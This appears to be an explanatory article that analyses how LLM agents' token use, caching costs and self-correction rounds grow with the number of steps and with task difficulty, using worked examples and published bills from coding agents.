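# The computational cost of multi-agent loops and tree search in LLM agents, and how it grows with task complexity

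## What an LLM agent's costs consist of

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces a continuation of it. An LLM agent is a program that uses one to carry out a task. It sends the model the task, performs whatever action the reply specifies, such as running a command or searching the web, sends back the result, and repeats this until the model gives a final answer. An agent can need hundreds of model calls for a single task, while a chatbot usually needs one per reply, so the agent costs far more. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on eight models 500 bugs to fix in real software projects. On average, the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as a multi-turn chat about code.

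How fast an agent's cost grows as tasks get harder depends on how the agent works, what one counts as cost, and how one defines difficulty.

### Tokens and context

A token may be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, and 75 words make roughly 100 tokens, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Providers bill by the token and distinguish input tokens, which the agent program sends, from output tokens, which the model generates. Output includes the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Users mostly do not see this reasoning, but they pay for it at the output rate. In eight customer-service episodes described in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor design, reasoning made up 86% of what the agent wrote.

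The context is all the text the model receives in one call. A model retains nothing between calls, so the context has to contain the instructions, the task, the model's own earlier outputs and the results of every tool it has used. It also includes descriptions of the available tools. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists 325 tokens for the command-line tool with Claude Opus 5 and about 6,600 for a set of browser tools, before the agent has used either. A model's context window limits its input and output together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 128,000 can be output.

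### Reading, writing and the KV cache

A model call has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens together and produces the first output token. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. According to *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026), computing speed usually limits prefill, while memory speed usually limits decode. One long input can occupy a whole graphics processor (GPU) during prefill. Decode is limited by memory because the GPU must fetch the model's parameters again at every step and does relatively little arithmetic with them. Bai and colleagues say output tokens have the highest price because they are generated one at a time.

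The KV cache connects the two phases. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the model consults when it processes later tokens. Storing them avoids redundant computation, the purpose given in *Don't Break the Cache* (2026). For the memory this takes, *HBF Sucks?* (2026) gives a formula:

bytes = 2 × N × L × H × D × b

Here N is the number of tokens kept, L the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values within a layer), D the length of each key or value list, and b the bytes per number. The factor of 2 counts both keys and values. For a given model and number format, only N varies, so memory grows in proportion to the text kept. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the cache for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, at about 500 kilobytes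 per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens would take about 50 gigabytes.

A provider can also keep the cache between calls. If the next context begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the model only has to process what comes after it, and the provider bills the repeated part at a discounted rate for cache reads. Agents depend heavily on this. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob et al., 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The median model call read about 119,000 tokens from the cache, processed 875 new input tokens and generated 214 output tokens.

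Using cached text still takes work, because the model reads the whole cache for every token it generates. For an input of S tokens and an output of T tokens, total cache reads grow as TS + T², according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026). The T² term matters in a chat with a long answer, but for an agent the TS term is far larger. With the median figures from Zhu and colleagues, the model reads cache entries about 25 million times for the input and only about 23,000 times for its new output.

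### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The agent program assembles a context from its instructions, its list of tools and the request, and calls the model. The model reasons and then returns a tool call, in this case a command that prints the file. The program runs the command, appends the call and the printed text to the context, and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call.

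A step is one model call together with the tool action and result that follow it. Sources use different terms, which makes their figures easy to misread. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's message to the final reply, while *TurnCost* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses it for a single step. Bai and colleagues call a step a "round". That word is more useful for one pass of self-correction or one exchange of messages among agents, either of which may contain many steps.

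Most requests are short. Zhu and colleagues counted 8.8 model calls per request on average, but in at least half of the requests the agent returned tool results to the model no more than once. At the 99th percentile, it did so 86 times. A few very long runs therefore account for much of the total cost, and the average is a poor guide to the typical request.

Developers add computation to this basic loop in three main ways.

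In self-correction, the agent produces an attempt, a checker evaluates it, and the agent revises it. The checker may be a test suite, a second model or the agent itself.

In a multi-agent system, a lead agent usually divides the task among other agents, each of which works on its part in its own context. Sending messages between agents and combining their work require additional computation.

In tree search, the agent tries several continuations from the same point, scores the unfinished results and continues from the promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, the best-known version, repeats this in cycles called iterations.

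*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating revision, sampling and search as interchangeable ways of spending one "budget", because they fail differently. An agent that revises a single line of work has to notice its own early mistakes. Sampling many complete answers avoids that problem but depends on picking the right one at the end, and a flawed scoring rule can choose worse answers as the number of candidates grows. Search needs usable scores earlier, while the work is still incomplete.

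### What to count as cost

Tokens are easiest to count, but their number is a poor guide to cost because their prices differ so much. OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million new input tokens, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. At these prices, a step with the median token counts from Zhu and colleagues costs about 14 cents, including 12 cents for cache reads, even though those are the cheapest kind of token. Without a cache, the same step would cost $1.21. The cache discount also varies by provider. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 for new input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads, which brings the step down to about 4 cents. These estimates leave out the surcharge for writing to the cache and ignore that different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. OpenAI also doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates, and raises its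 output rate by half, for any call with more than 272,000 input tokens.

Elapsed time is how long the user waits. It is the sum of prefill, decode and tool running time over all the steps that must happen one after another. Customers can pay more for faster results or less for slower ones. Fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the token price, while OpenAI and Anthropic both halve the price on the models they offer for batch jobs, which return results later. A GPU that serves sixteen agents at once generates more tokens per second in total than it would for one, but each agent's step takes longer, as *Exstill* notes, so an operator can increase throughput while making every customer wait longer.

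Memory matters mostly to whoever runs the model, since long contexts limit how many agents one machine can serve. Energy is the electricity the hardware consumes. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens as a stand-in for both. This is reasonable as a first approximation, but a token read from the cache and a newly written token put quite different loads on the machine.

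The measures can diverge, as in this invented example, where an agent must make three independent repairs to a program. In the first arrangement, one call reads 20,000 tokens of code and writes all three repairs, at 3,000 tokens each. In the second, three calls run at the same time, and each reads the code and writes one repair. A fourth call then reads the three repairs and writes 1,000 tokens to reconcile them. The example assumes that the model writes 50 tokens per second, that reading time is negligible, and that prices are those of Claude Fable 5.2 without caching.

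| | One call | Three parallel calls, then a merge |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 29,000 | 79,000 |
| Money | $0.52 | $0.95 |
| Elapsed time | 180 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Most tokens held in KV caches at once | 29,000 | 69,000 |

The parallel arrangement takes less than half the time but needs 2.7 times the tokens. *SquidAgent* (2026), a proposal for scheduling parallel agents, distinguishes two hidden sources of overhead that correspond to the extra tokens. Workers reconstruct a context that a single agent would already have, and their outputs must be reconciled. If two of the three calls could read the code from a cache, the cost would fall to about 64 cents, though the token count would stay at 79,000.

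The 80-second figure is optimistic because a parallel stage lasts as long as its slowest call. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) compares this to rolling three dice and keeping the highest, which gives an average of 4.96 instead of the 3.5 for a single die.

A model that needs several independent pieces of information can save tokens by requesting them in parallel, in a single step, instead of one at a time. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* guide recommends this for coding loops, since each extra step uses tokens as well as time.

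The same trade-off is harder to measure at a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) reported that dozens of agents took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of the theorem. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the result, which took 30 hours according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The second team had many times the agents and took roughly a ninth of the time, but it also used a newer model, so these two runs don't show how much of the speedup came from adding agents.

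### What makes a task complex

"Complex" has at least five meanings in this literature, and they drive different costs.

The simplest measure of a task's complexity is the number of steps it needs. For coding agents, this is also a good predictor of cost. In *TurnCost*, the number of steps accounts for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of a run's cost, while the size of the tool results accounts for 4%. However, the number of steps is known only after the run, and an inefficient agent takes more steps on the same task.

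Depth of dependence is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Ten unrelated lookups can run at the same time, but if each answer supplies the next question, they must run one after another, however many agents are available. Greater depth therefore raises the minimum elapsed time, even when it doesn't change the token count.

The number of options at each point matters most in tree search, where it becomes the branching factor. A short task can still have many options at each point, as a chess problem does. The number of tools has a smaller effect. Each extra tool adds its description to the context and gives the model another tool it could choose by mistake.

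Researchers also rate tasks by the time a skilled human would need. They can estimate this beforehand and without reference to any agent, but it is only loosely related to how many tokens agents use. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32 between experts' time estimates and token use, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree completely.

### Kinds of growth

The easiest way to tell kinds of growth apart is to double the size of the task, however size is measured, and see what happens to the cost. The cost doubles under linear growth and quadruples under quadratic growth. Both are power laws, in which cost is proportional to size raised to a fixed exponent k, so each doubling of size multiplies the cost by 2^k. Under exponential growth, each unit added to the size multiplies the cost by a fixed factor, so doubling the size roughly squares the cost.

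| Growth | Cost at size 10 | Size 20 | Size 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (n) | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Power law with exponent 1.5 | 32 | 89 | 253 |
| Quadratic (n²) | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Exponential (2ⁿ) | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |

Doubling the budget allows a task twice as large under linear growth and about 1.4 times as large under quadratic growth. Under the exponential growth in the table's last row, it allows a task one unit larger.

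When each step of an agent carries the earlier history forward and adds to it, total input tokens grow quadratically with the number of steps. *Agentic Context Management* (2026), *The Harness Effect* (2026) and *Green SARC* (2026) each derive this result. Logs support it, as Zhu and colleagues found that contexts, when they grew, grew by an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens per step, so the growth is additive. Many writers say "exponential" when they mean "quadratic" or simply "fast". Bai and colleagues, for example, attribute the expense of agents to "the exponential growth of input tokens", though their set-up also adds to the history at each step. If a context began at 1,000 tokens and doubled at every step, it would overflow GPT-6 Astra's window at the eleventh doubling.

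He and colleagues likewise write of the "exponential consumption" of tokens, but their evidence is that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, rose from 0.4 trillion to 27 trillion tokens in 15 months. This shows the market growing over time, which could happen even if each task used the same number of tokens as before. Computation per task does grow exponentially in one prominent case, a tree search that follows every option at every level.

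## How re-reading makes one agent's cost grow with the square of its steps

When an agent keeps its full history, the model re-reads text added at step 10 of a 100-step run at each of the 90 later steps, whether or not that text is still needed. Total input therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, even when each step adds the same amount of text and no step fails.

### Adding up the steps

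Suppose the agent starts with a fixed prompt of S tokens, which holds the instructions, tool descriptions and task, and each step adds a tokens of model output and tool results. Step 1 reads S tokens, step 2 reads S + a, and step N reads S + (N − 1)a. Over all the steps, this comes to

total input = N·S + a·N(N − 1)/2

The fixed prompt adds N·S to the total, and the history adds a × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)). The sum in brackets equals N(N − 1)/2, which is about half the square of N.

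Suppose the fixed prompt S is 5,000 tokens and each step adds a = 2,000 tokens, slightly more than the average growth in the logs of Zhu and colleagues. Over 50 steps, the model reads 250,000 tokens of fixed prompt and 2.45 million tokens of history, for a total of 2.7 million. Over 100 steps, it reads 500,000 tokens of prompt and 9.9 million of history, for a total of 10.4 million. Doubling the steps therefore multiplies the input by 3.9. The context is longest at step 100, when it holds 203,000 tokens, and the run's total input is 51 times that.

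The total number of tokens an agent re-reads depends on both the final length of its context and the number of calls it took to get there. In *expensively quadratic* (February 2026), exe.dev, the company behind the coding agent Shelley, describes the cost of re-reading as tokens times calls, rather than tokens squared. Ignoring the fixed prompt, an agent that reaches 100,000 tokens in 25 calls of 4,000 tokens each reads 1.2 million tokens of history, while one that gets there in 200 calls of 500 tokens each reads about 10 million.

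### What the cache discount changes

With a working cache, you pay the full input price only the first time the model reads each piece of text. In the example, new text totals S + a(N − 1) tokens, or 103,000 over 50 steps and 203,000 over 100. The rest of the input is text the model has already read. The table converts the totals to full-price equivalents, the number of new input tokens that would cost the same.

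| Price of old text | 50 steps | 100 steps | Effect of doubling the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as new text | 2.70 million | 10.40 million | × 3.9 |
| One tenth | 0.36 million | 1.22 million | × 3.4 |
| One fortieth | 0.17 million | 0.46 million | × 2.7 |
| Free | 0.10 million | 0.20 million | × 2.0 |

Charging for re-read text at a tenth of the normal price cuts the input bill by a factor of 7.4 at 50 steps and 8.5 at 100, but doubling the steps from 50 to 100 still more than triples the bill. The bill would grow linearly only if re-reading were free. A deeper discount delays the quadratic growth. At a tenth of the normal price, re-read text costs more in total than new text from step 20 onwards, and at a fortieth, from step 80. The bill then grows more steeply, so even at a fortieth, going from 200 steps to 400 multiplies it by 3.4.

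OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached tokens on all three GPT-6 models, and Anthropic charges a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Google lists a tenth for the older Gemini 3 Pro Preview, plus an hourly storage charge.

Anthropic's lower ratio dates from September, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and cut the price of cache reads by 75% but left the base price at $10, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). alexcloudstar's *Claude Fable 5.1 Review* reports that Anthropic estimated from its own August usage that the cut would lower typical bills by about 25% and highly agentic ones by up to 45%. If those savings came only from the cheaper cache reads, cache reads had made up about a third of a typical bill and up to 60% of a highly agentic one.

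The table leaves out two charges that grow only linearly, one for writing new text to the cache and one for generating output. OpenAI bills cache writes at 1.25 times the input price. Anthropic lists the same rate for Fable 5.1 if the cache lasts five minutes, and twice the input price if it lasts an hour. Including cache writes at the 1.25 rate raises the 100-step total in the second row by 4%. Generating a token costs 50 times as much as reading one from the cache with GPT-6 Astra, and 200 times as much with Fable 5.2. If an Astra agent writes a token at step 10, re-reading it has cost about as much as generating it by step 60.

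The table is also based on a cache that never expires. If the user of the 100-step run took a long break before the last step, the model would have to process all 203,000 tokens as new, which would add about 15% to the run's input bill at the one-tenth rate. Zhu and colleagues found that cache misses began after gaps of five minutes, and that almost every step missed the cache after gaps of an hour. They estimate that keeping caches alive while users read and think would have saved at most 12.8% of the developers' total cost.

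### Re-reading, attention and memory

Billed re-reading is easy to confuse with two physical quantities that also grow with the square of the number of steps. Caching affects each differently.

Billed re-reading is the total number of input tokens across all calls, which is 10.4 million in the 100-step example. Caching lowers the price of most of these tokens but not their number. The price falls because the provider only has to run the 203,000 new tokens through every layer of the model, and the number of new tokens grows linearly with the number of steps.

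In attention, the model compares each token with the ones before it. The standard design makes about T²/2 comparisons for a text of T tokens in each attention head of each layer, so the work grows with the square of the text's length even within a single call. An agent without a cache repeats these comparisons at every step, so their total grows with the cube of the number of steps. In the example, it rises from 94 billion comparisons at 50 steps to 707 billion at 100. With caching, the model compares each pair of tokens only once, which reduces the totals to 5 billion at 50 steps and 21 billion at 100. Growth is still quadratic because each new token must be compared with all the earlier ones. Models with sparse attention do less of this work because they compare each token with only some of the earlier text.

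The effect on speed is smaller than one might expect from these numbers, since attention is only part of what the model computes. In the Codex logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median writing speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 tokens of context to about 55 with 185,000. Speeds also varied widely among calls with similar contexts.

Memory held over time is the size of the KV cache multiplied by how long the provider keeps it. If every step takes equally long, a run with twice as many steps lasts twice as long and holds about twice as much text on average, so this product quadruples. Caching between calls causes this memory use rather than reducing it, because a provider that discarded the cache after each call could give the memory to another user.

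Google charges for this quantity as storage, at $4.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. An average step in the logs took 28 seconds, including the tools. At that pace, storing the example's history at Google's rate would cost about 10 cents over 50 steps and 37 cents over 100. Cache reads in the 100-step run would add roughly $2.

Operators also have to store the caches of agents whose users have stopped to think. Zhu and colleagues calculated that keeping idle caches for an hour instead of a minute would raise the share of input served from the cache from 85% to 99%. It would also increase the amount of cache held by idle sessions from 0.7 to 5.1 times the amount held by active ones.

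### Published bills

The exe.dev analysis breaks down one ordinary session in which an agent built a software feature for $12.93. Cache reads accounted for half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and for 87% by the end. Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cache reads at the time. exe.dev also plotted 250 randomly chosen Shelley conversations and found that their cost curves varied widely. Some agents wrote a lot of code and spent more on output, others read large parts of a codebase, and some had to cache their context again because the user had been away too long.

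*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) gives the largest bill with a full breakdown. It covers one developer at the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Pegatron who used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 for 28 days. The agent made 31,901 model calls with 15.3 billion input tokens, an average of about 480,000 per call. The cache supplied 99.3% of all input tokens.

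| Item | Cost at list prices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $7,601 | 86.5% |
| Cache writes | $675 | 7.7% |
| Output | $504 | 5.7% |
| Other new input | $5 | 0.1% |
| Total | $8,785 | |

Without caching, the same tokens would have cost $77,059, nearly nine times as much. That is close to the largest saving possible when cache reads cost a tenth as much as new input. Cache reads still made up most of the remaining cost, because the agent read about 140 tokens from the cache for every token of new input. At the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, where cache reads cost a fortieth as much as new input, the same token counts would cost about $4,900, assuming that cache writes still cost 1.25 times as much as new input. Cache reads would still be 62% of that total.

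These figures reflect one developer's habits on one project. Zhu and colleagues studied a broader sample, 4,265 sessions by 43 people, and found that cache reads made up a smaller share of total cost, 59.5%. The average call in their sample read about a third as much context as the average call at Pegatron, so there was less to re-read. Session costs varied widely, with a mean of $9.70 and a median of $0.61, and one in a hundred sessions cost $178 or more.

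### Short runs, sudden jumps and loops without history

Quadratic growth takes some time to appear because the fixed prompt accounts for most of the total input until about step 1 + 2S/a. That is step 6 in the worked example, but step 61 for an agent that has 60,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and adds 2,000 tokens per step. Going from 5 steps to 10 multiplies this second agent's total input by less than 2.2, which is almost linear.

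Many real sessions end while new input still costs more than cache reads. Half of the sessions in Zhu and colleagues' logs had at most 15 steps in which the agent continued from a tool result. Median spending per session was $0.24 on new input and $0.17 on cache reads. At the 99th percentile, cache reads cost more, at $111 compared with $46.50 for new input.

In *Watch out for cache read costs*, Alderson prices a hypothetical session that starts with 60,000 tokens and adds 5,500 per turn. With Claude Opus 5, 20 turns cost $2.32 and 100 turns cost $21.34. Five times as many turns therefore cost 9 times as much, less than the 25 times that pure quadratic growth would give, because the costs of the fixed prompt, new text and output grow linearly. Cache reads rise from 45% to 76% of the total cost. Alderson also calculates that an agent that needs 10% fewer turns costs about 16% less per run.

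A short request can still be expensive late in a long session because the agent re-reads everything already in the context. exe.dev therefore suggests starting new conversations more often, even though the agent must then reorient itself. In the worked example, at the one-tenth price, another 50 steps after the first 100 would cost 1.36 million full-price equivalents, against 0.36 million for 50 steps in a fresh context. The fresh start would be cheaper unless the agent needed more than about 56 extra steps to recover what it had lost.

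Real agents also add different numbers of tokens at each step. A large tool result raises the cost of every later step, so it adds more to the total the earlier it arrives. If a 30,000-token file enters the 100-step run at step 10, and re-reading is billed at one-tenth of the full price, the file adds the equivalent of 300,000 full-price tokens, a quarter of the original total. At step 90, the same file adds 60,000.

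Some agent programs respond by refusing to return large results in full. According to exe.dev, this is a mistake, because the agent will read the whole file anyway and will need more calls to do it. Suppose the context already holds 100,000 tokens. Reading a 30,000-token file in five parts instead of one takes four extra calls, which re-read 460,000 more tokens. Even at a tenth of the normal price per token, this re-reading costs more than reading the file itself. The argument fails if the agent finds what it needs in the first part.

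Pricing rules can also make costs jump. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input rates above a threshold that an agent with the example's growth would cross at step 135, raising the input cost of a single step from about 29 cents to 59. Under a similar rule, the older GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly cheaper than Claude Opus 5 at 20 turns in Alderson's session, but 70% more expensive at 100.

The number of tokens read grows linearly with the number of steps if the loop does not carry its history. A program that classifies 100 documents of 2,000 tokens in separate calls, each with the same 5,000-token prompt, reads 700,000 tokens, and doubling the number of documents doubles that total. An agent that regularly replaces its history with a summary (compaction) also avoids quadratic growth over long runs, because its context can't grow past a set limit.

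Dropping history can cost more than keeping it, because the cache only works on text that is unchanged from the start of the prompt. An agent that keeps no history but rewrites a 20,000-token set of notes at each step would read 2.5 million tokens over 100 steps, a quarter of what the agent with full history reads. But the notes are new each time, so they are charged at full price. If cached tokens cost one-tenth as much, the agent's input costs the equivalent of 2.05 million full-price tokens, against 1.22 million for the agent that keeps everything. The note-taking agent would cost less only if its notes stayed under about 11,700 tokens.

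### Cache prices and providers' costs

Alderson believes that cache reads are extremely profitable for the leading AI companies. In the 100-turn session with Claude Opus 5, they cost $16.31. Alderson assumes that each turn takes two minutes and that the cache needs 30 kilobytes per token, so the provider holds about 10 gigabytes for 3.3 hours. By that estimate, the customer pays about 50 cents per gigabyte-hour, while Amazon rents out ordinary computer memory for well under a cent.

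Using the price of ordinary memory understates the cost of holding the cache, which has to be in the GPU's own, much more expensive memory while the model writes. Peng and colleagues price four Nvidia B200 GPUs at $16 an hour. Together the GPUs have about 750 gigabytes of memory, of which the parameters of the model the team ran, GLM-5.2, take up 465. Dividing the whole rent among the remaining 285 gigabytes gives 5.6 cents per gigabyte-hour, at which holding the cache for Alderson's session would cost $1.85. That is a ninth of what the customer pays for cache reads, even though this calculation assigns the entire rent to the cache and customers pay separately for new input and output.

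The least certain number in both calculations is the cache size, which Alderson had to guess. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that compresses its caches heavily, fits a million tokens into about 5 gigabytes, or 5 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 500 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the session's cache would take 165 gigabytes, and keeping it on the GPUs throughout would cost about $30, more than the customer pays. A provider could reduce this cost by moving the cache to cheaper storage while tools run, but Alderson acknowledges that the networking needed to do this at scale is complex and expensive.

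Market prices suggest that the usual one-tenth rate is well above cost, at least for some models. According to Alderson, DeepSeek sells cache reads at a tenth of what other companies charge for the same model. He also mentions rumours that DeepSeek will raise the price. Anthropic's 75% cut could mean that its margin was large, that it found a cheaper way to store caches, or that it was willing to earn less on them.

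Running one's own hardware removes the charge for re-reading, but the hardware costs money even when it is idle. After the 28 days with Claude, the developer at Pegatron spent another 28 with GLM models on the company's own GPUs. The shared hardware cost $2,560 in total, much less than the Claude bill. However, it cost $2.83 per million tokens processed, compared with $0.57 for Claude. Peng and colleagues attribute the higher rate partly to low utilisation.

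Whatever the margin, customers pay each time the model reads a cache, while the provider's cost of holding it depends on how long it lasts. Codex, for instance, often calls the model only to check whether an earlier command has finished, and the reply is about 40 tokens long. With the median Codex context of about 116,000 cached tokens, each check costs 12 cents in cache reads at GPT-6 Astra's rates. Checking ten times during a five-minute test costs $1.16, and waiting to check once costs 12 cents, although the provider holds the same cache for five minutes either way.

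## What self-correction rounds cost when the task is hard

A self-correcting agent can try again when it fails. Harder tasks need more attempts, so total computation can increase even when no single attempt gets longer. The increase depends on how much earlier work the agent re-reads in each round and how reliably the checker recognises a good result.

### How the loops work

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write, criticise and revise. The model first writes a draft. In a second call, it receives the task and the draft and gives specific feedback, and in a third, it rewrites the draft using that feedback. The last two calls make up a round, and rounds repeat until the feedback indicates that the draft is good enough or the loop reaches its limit, set at four rounds in these experiments. In one example, the model drafts a program that adds the numbers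 from 1 to N one by one. In its feedback, it describes this as slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it uses in the next draft.

The feedback prompt contains only the latest draft, but the rewriting prompt contains all earlier drafts and the feedback on them, to help the model avoid repeating mistakes. The model therefore processes more text in each round than in the one before.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for agents that take many steps. The agent makes a complete attempt, and an evaluator (a set of tests, a hand-written rule or another model call) judges it. After a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next. The program saves the reflection and restarts the task. In one example, an agent in a simulated household had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked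 up the mug but tried to use the lamp at the wrong desk. In its reflection, the agent noted which desk the lamp was on, and its second attempt succeeded.

Reflexion usually keeps only the last one to three reflections, so the agent reads little more in its tenth round than in its fourth. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still limits the agent to three reflections.

The same pattern appears when specialised agents share the work. *CLIMATEAGENT* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a question about the climate into a report. A planning agent divides the task, data agents write download scripts, and coding agents write the analysis and the report. After a coding agent writes a script, a model call checks whether the method makes scientific sense, and the system runs the script. If it crashes, the system adds the error message to the prompt for the next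 version. In one task, a script to map sea temperatures failed because the data had one dimension too many, and the agent needed two more versions to fix it.

### The expected number of rounds

If each round succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier rounds, and a perfect checker stops the loop at the first success, the loop takes 1/p rounds on average. If the agent processes one unit of text in every round, the expected total is 1/p units. Reflexion keeps the amount of text per round roughly constant because it limits the agent's memory.

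If the agent re-reads all earlier rounds, as in Self-Refine, it processes n units in round n. A loop that stops after n rounds has then processed 1 + 2 + … + n units, which equals (n² + n)/2. For this kind of loop, the average of n is 1/p and the average of n² is (2 − p)/p², so

expected text processed = ½ × [(2 − p)/p² + 1/p] = 1/p²

| Chance of success per round | Expected rounds | Units if each round reads a fixed amount | Units if each round re-reads all earlier ones | The same, with re-read text at a tenth of the price |
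|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 295 |

When p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the number of rounds rises fivefold and the text processed rises 25-fold. Caching greatly limits the rise in cost at first, but by p = 0.02 re-reading makes up most of the bill, even with the caching discount.

A loop that stops after exactly ten rounds processes 55 units, but the average at p = 0.1 is 100 because a few very long runs account for much of the total. About 12% of runs continue past round 20, and each of those processes at least 231 units.

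A unit may already include the quadratic re-reading within one attempt. If a harder task doubles the steps per attempt and lowers p from 0.5 to 0.1, the input of a loop with capped memory rises about 20-fold, because each attempt needs four times as much input and the loop needs five times as many attempts on average.

The calculation assumes that attempts are equally long, that checking takes no compute and that the loop can run forever. Relaxing the first two assumptions changes the totals more than the pattern. A check that takes half as much compute as an attempt raises the total for a loop with capped memory by half at any p. A limit on rounds matters more, because tasks that would need more rounds than the limit fail instead. With at most seven rounds, a loop at p = 0.5 succeeds 99% of the time, while one at p = 0.1 succeeds 52% and uses 5.2 rounds on average.

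### Checkers that make mistakes

Now suppose the checker wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. At p = 0.1, the chance that a round produces a good answer and the checker accepts it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance that it produces a bad answer and the checker accepts it is also 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The loop therefore has a 0.18 probability of stopping each round and runs for about 5.6 rounds on average, and the accepted answer is right only half the time.

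| Chance of success per round | Expected rounds, perfect checker | Expected rounds, imperfect checker | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.6 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.3 | 8% |

The imperfect checker makes hard tasks look cheaper. However small p becomes, the loop takes at most ten rounds on average, because the checker will usually have accepted a wrong answer by then. An operator who looks only at the bill could mistake these early stops for efficiency.

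Nearly all the harm from checker errors comes from accepting bad answers. If the checker rejected 10% of good answers but never accepted a bad one, the loop at p = 0.1 would take an average of about 11 rounds and always end with a right answer. For 90% of final answers to be right at this p, the checker could accept at most about 1.1% of bad answers.

Shinn and colleagues ran into this problem with Reflexion when the model wrote the tests for its own programs. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. The 1.4% and 16.3% are shares of accepted programs, so they depend on the difficulty of the problems as well as the quality of the tests. In the example above, 2.7% of the answers the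 checker accepts would be wrong at p = 0.8, and 50% would be wrong at p = 0.1.

The tests also rejected correct programs, which made up 40% of rejections on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues consider this less serious than accepting an incorrect program, because the agent may identify the test as wrong and keep its code, whereas a wrong acceptance ends the loop.

### When p changes from round to round

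The most important assumption is that p stays constant. Feedback is meant to raise p, and when it does, the loop needs fewer than 1/p rounds on average. But p can also fall, because the agent has used up its best ideas or keeps making the same mistake. If p starts at 0.5 and halves every round, 29% of runs never succeed, so the expected compute is infinite unless the number of rounds is limited.

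Both patterns occur with Reflexion. In the household simulation, agents that used reflections solved 130 of 134 tasks and kept solving new ones up to the twelfth round, while agents that only retried stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. On 100 online shopping tasks, Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful.

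In *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, a paper from a student workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Simhadri (2026) tested agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash on benchmarks including FEVER, where an agent searches Wikipedia to decide whether a claim is true, false or undecidable. The Reflexion agent could make up to seven attempts and stopped as soon as its answer matched the correct label, so it had a perfect checker.

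In one of the experiment's three repetitions, a single attempt solved 63% of the claims. If each attempt had a 63% chance of success, regardless of the claim, up to seven attempts per claim would have solved 99.9% of them, with an average of 1.6 attempts. Reflexion actually solved 81%, with an average of 2.5.

Part of the difference arises because claims vary in difficulty. The easy ones leave the loop early, so the success rate among the rest falls even if p stays the same for each claim. This variation also makes average success rates misleading for budgeting. If half of all tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.1, the average p is 0.3. A budget based on that average would allow 3.3 rounds per task and 11 units with full re-reading, but the true averages are 6 rounds and 52 units.

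The agents also got stuck. Of the 125 FEVER runs in the quarter that used the most compute, 97 failed. All 97 had used up their attempts, and Simhadri classified 84 of them as repeating the same answer. More rounds would probably have used more compute with little benefit.

ClimateAgent shows how one uncorrected error can make every retry fail. In a cyclone task, the last agent looked for an earlier result in the wrong folder. The file existed, but all three attempts failed because nothing in the loop corrected the path.

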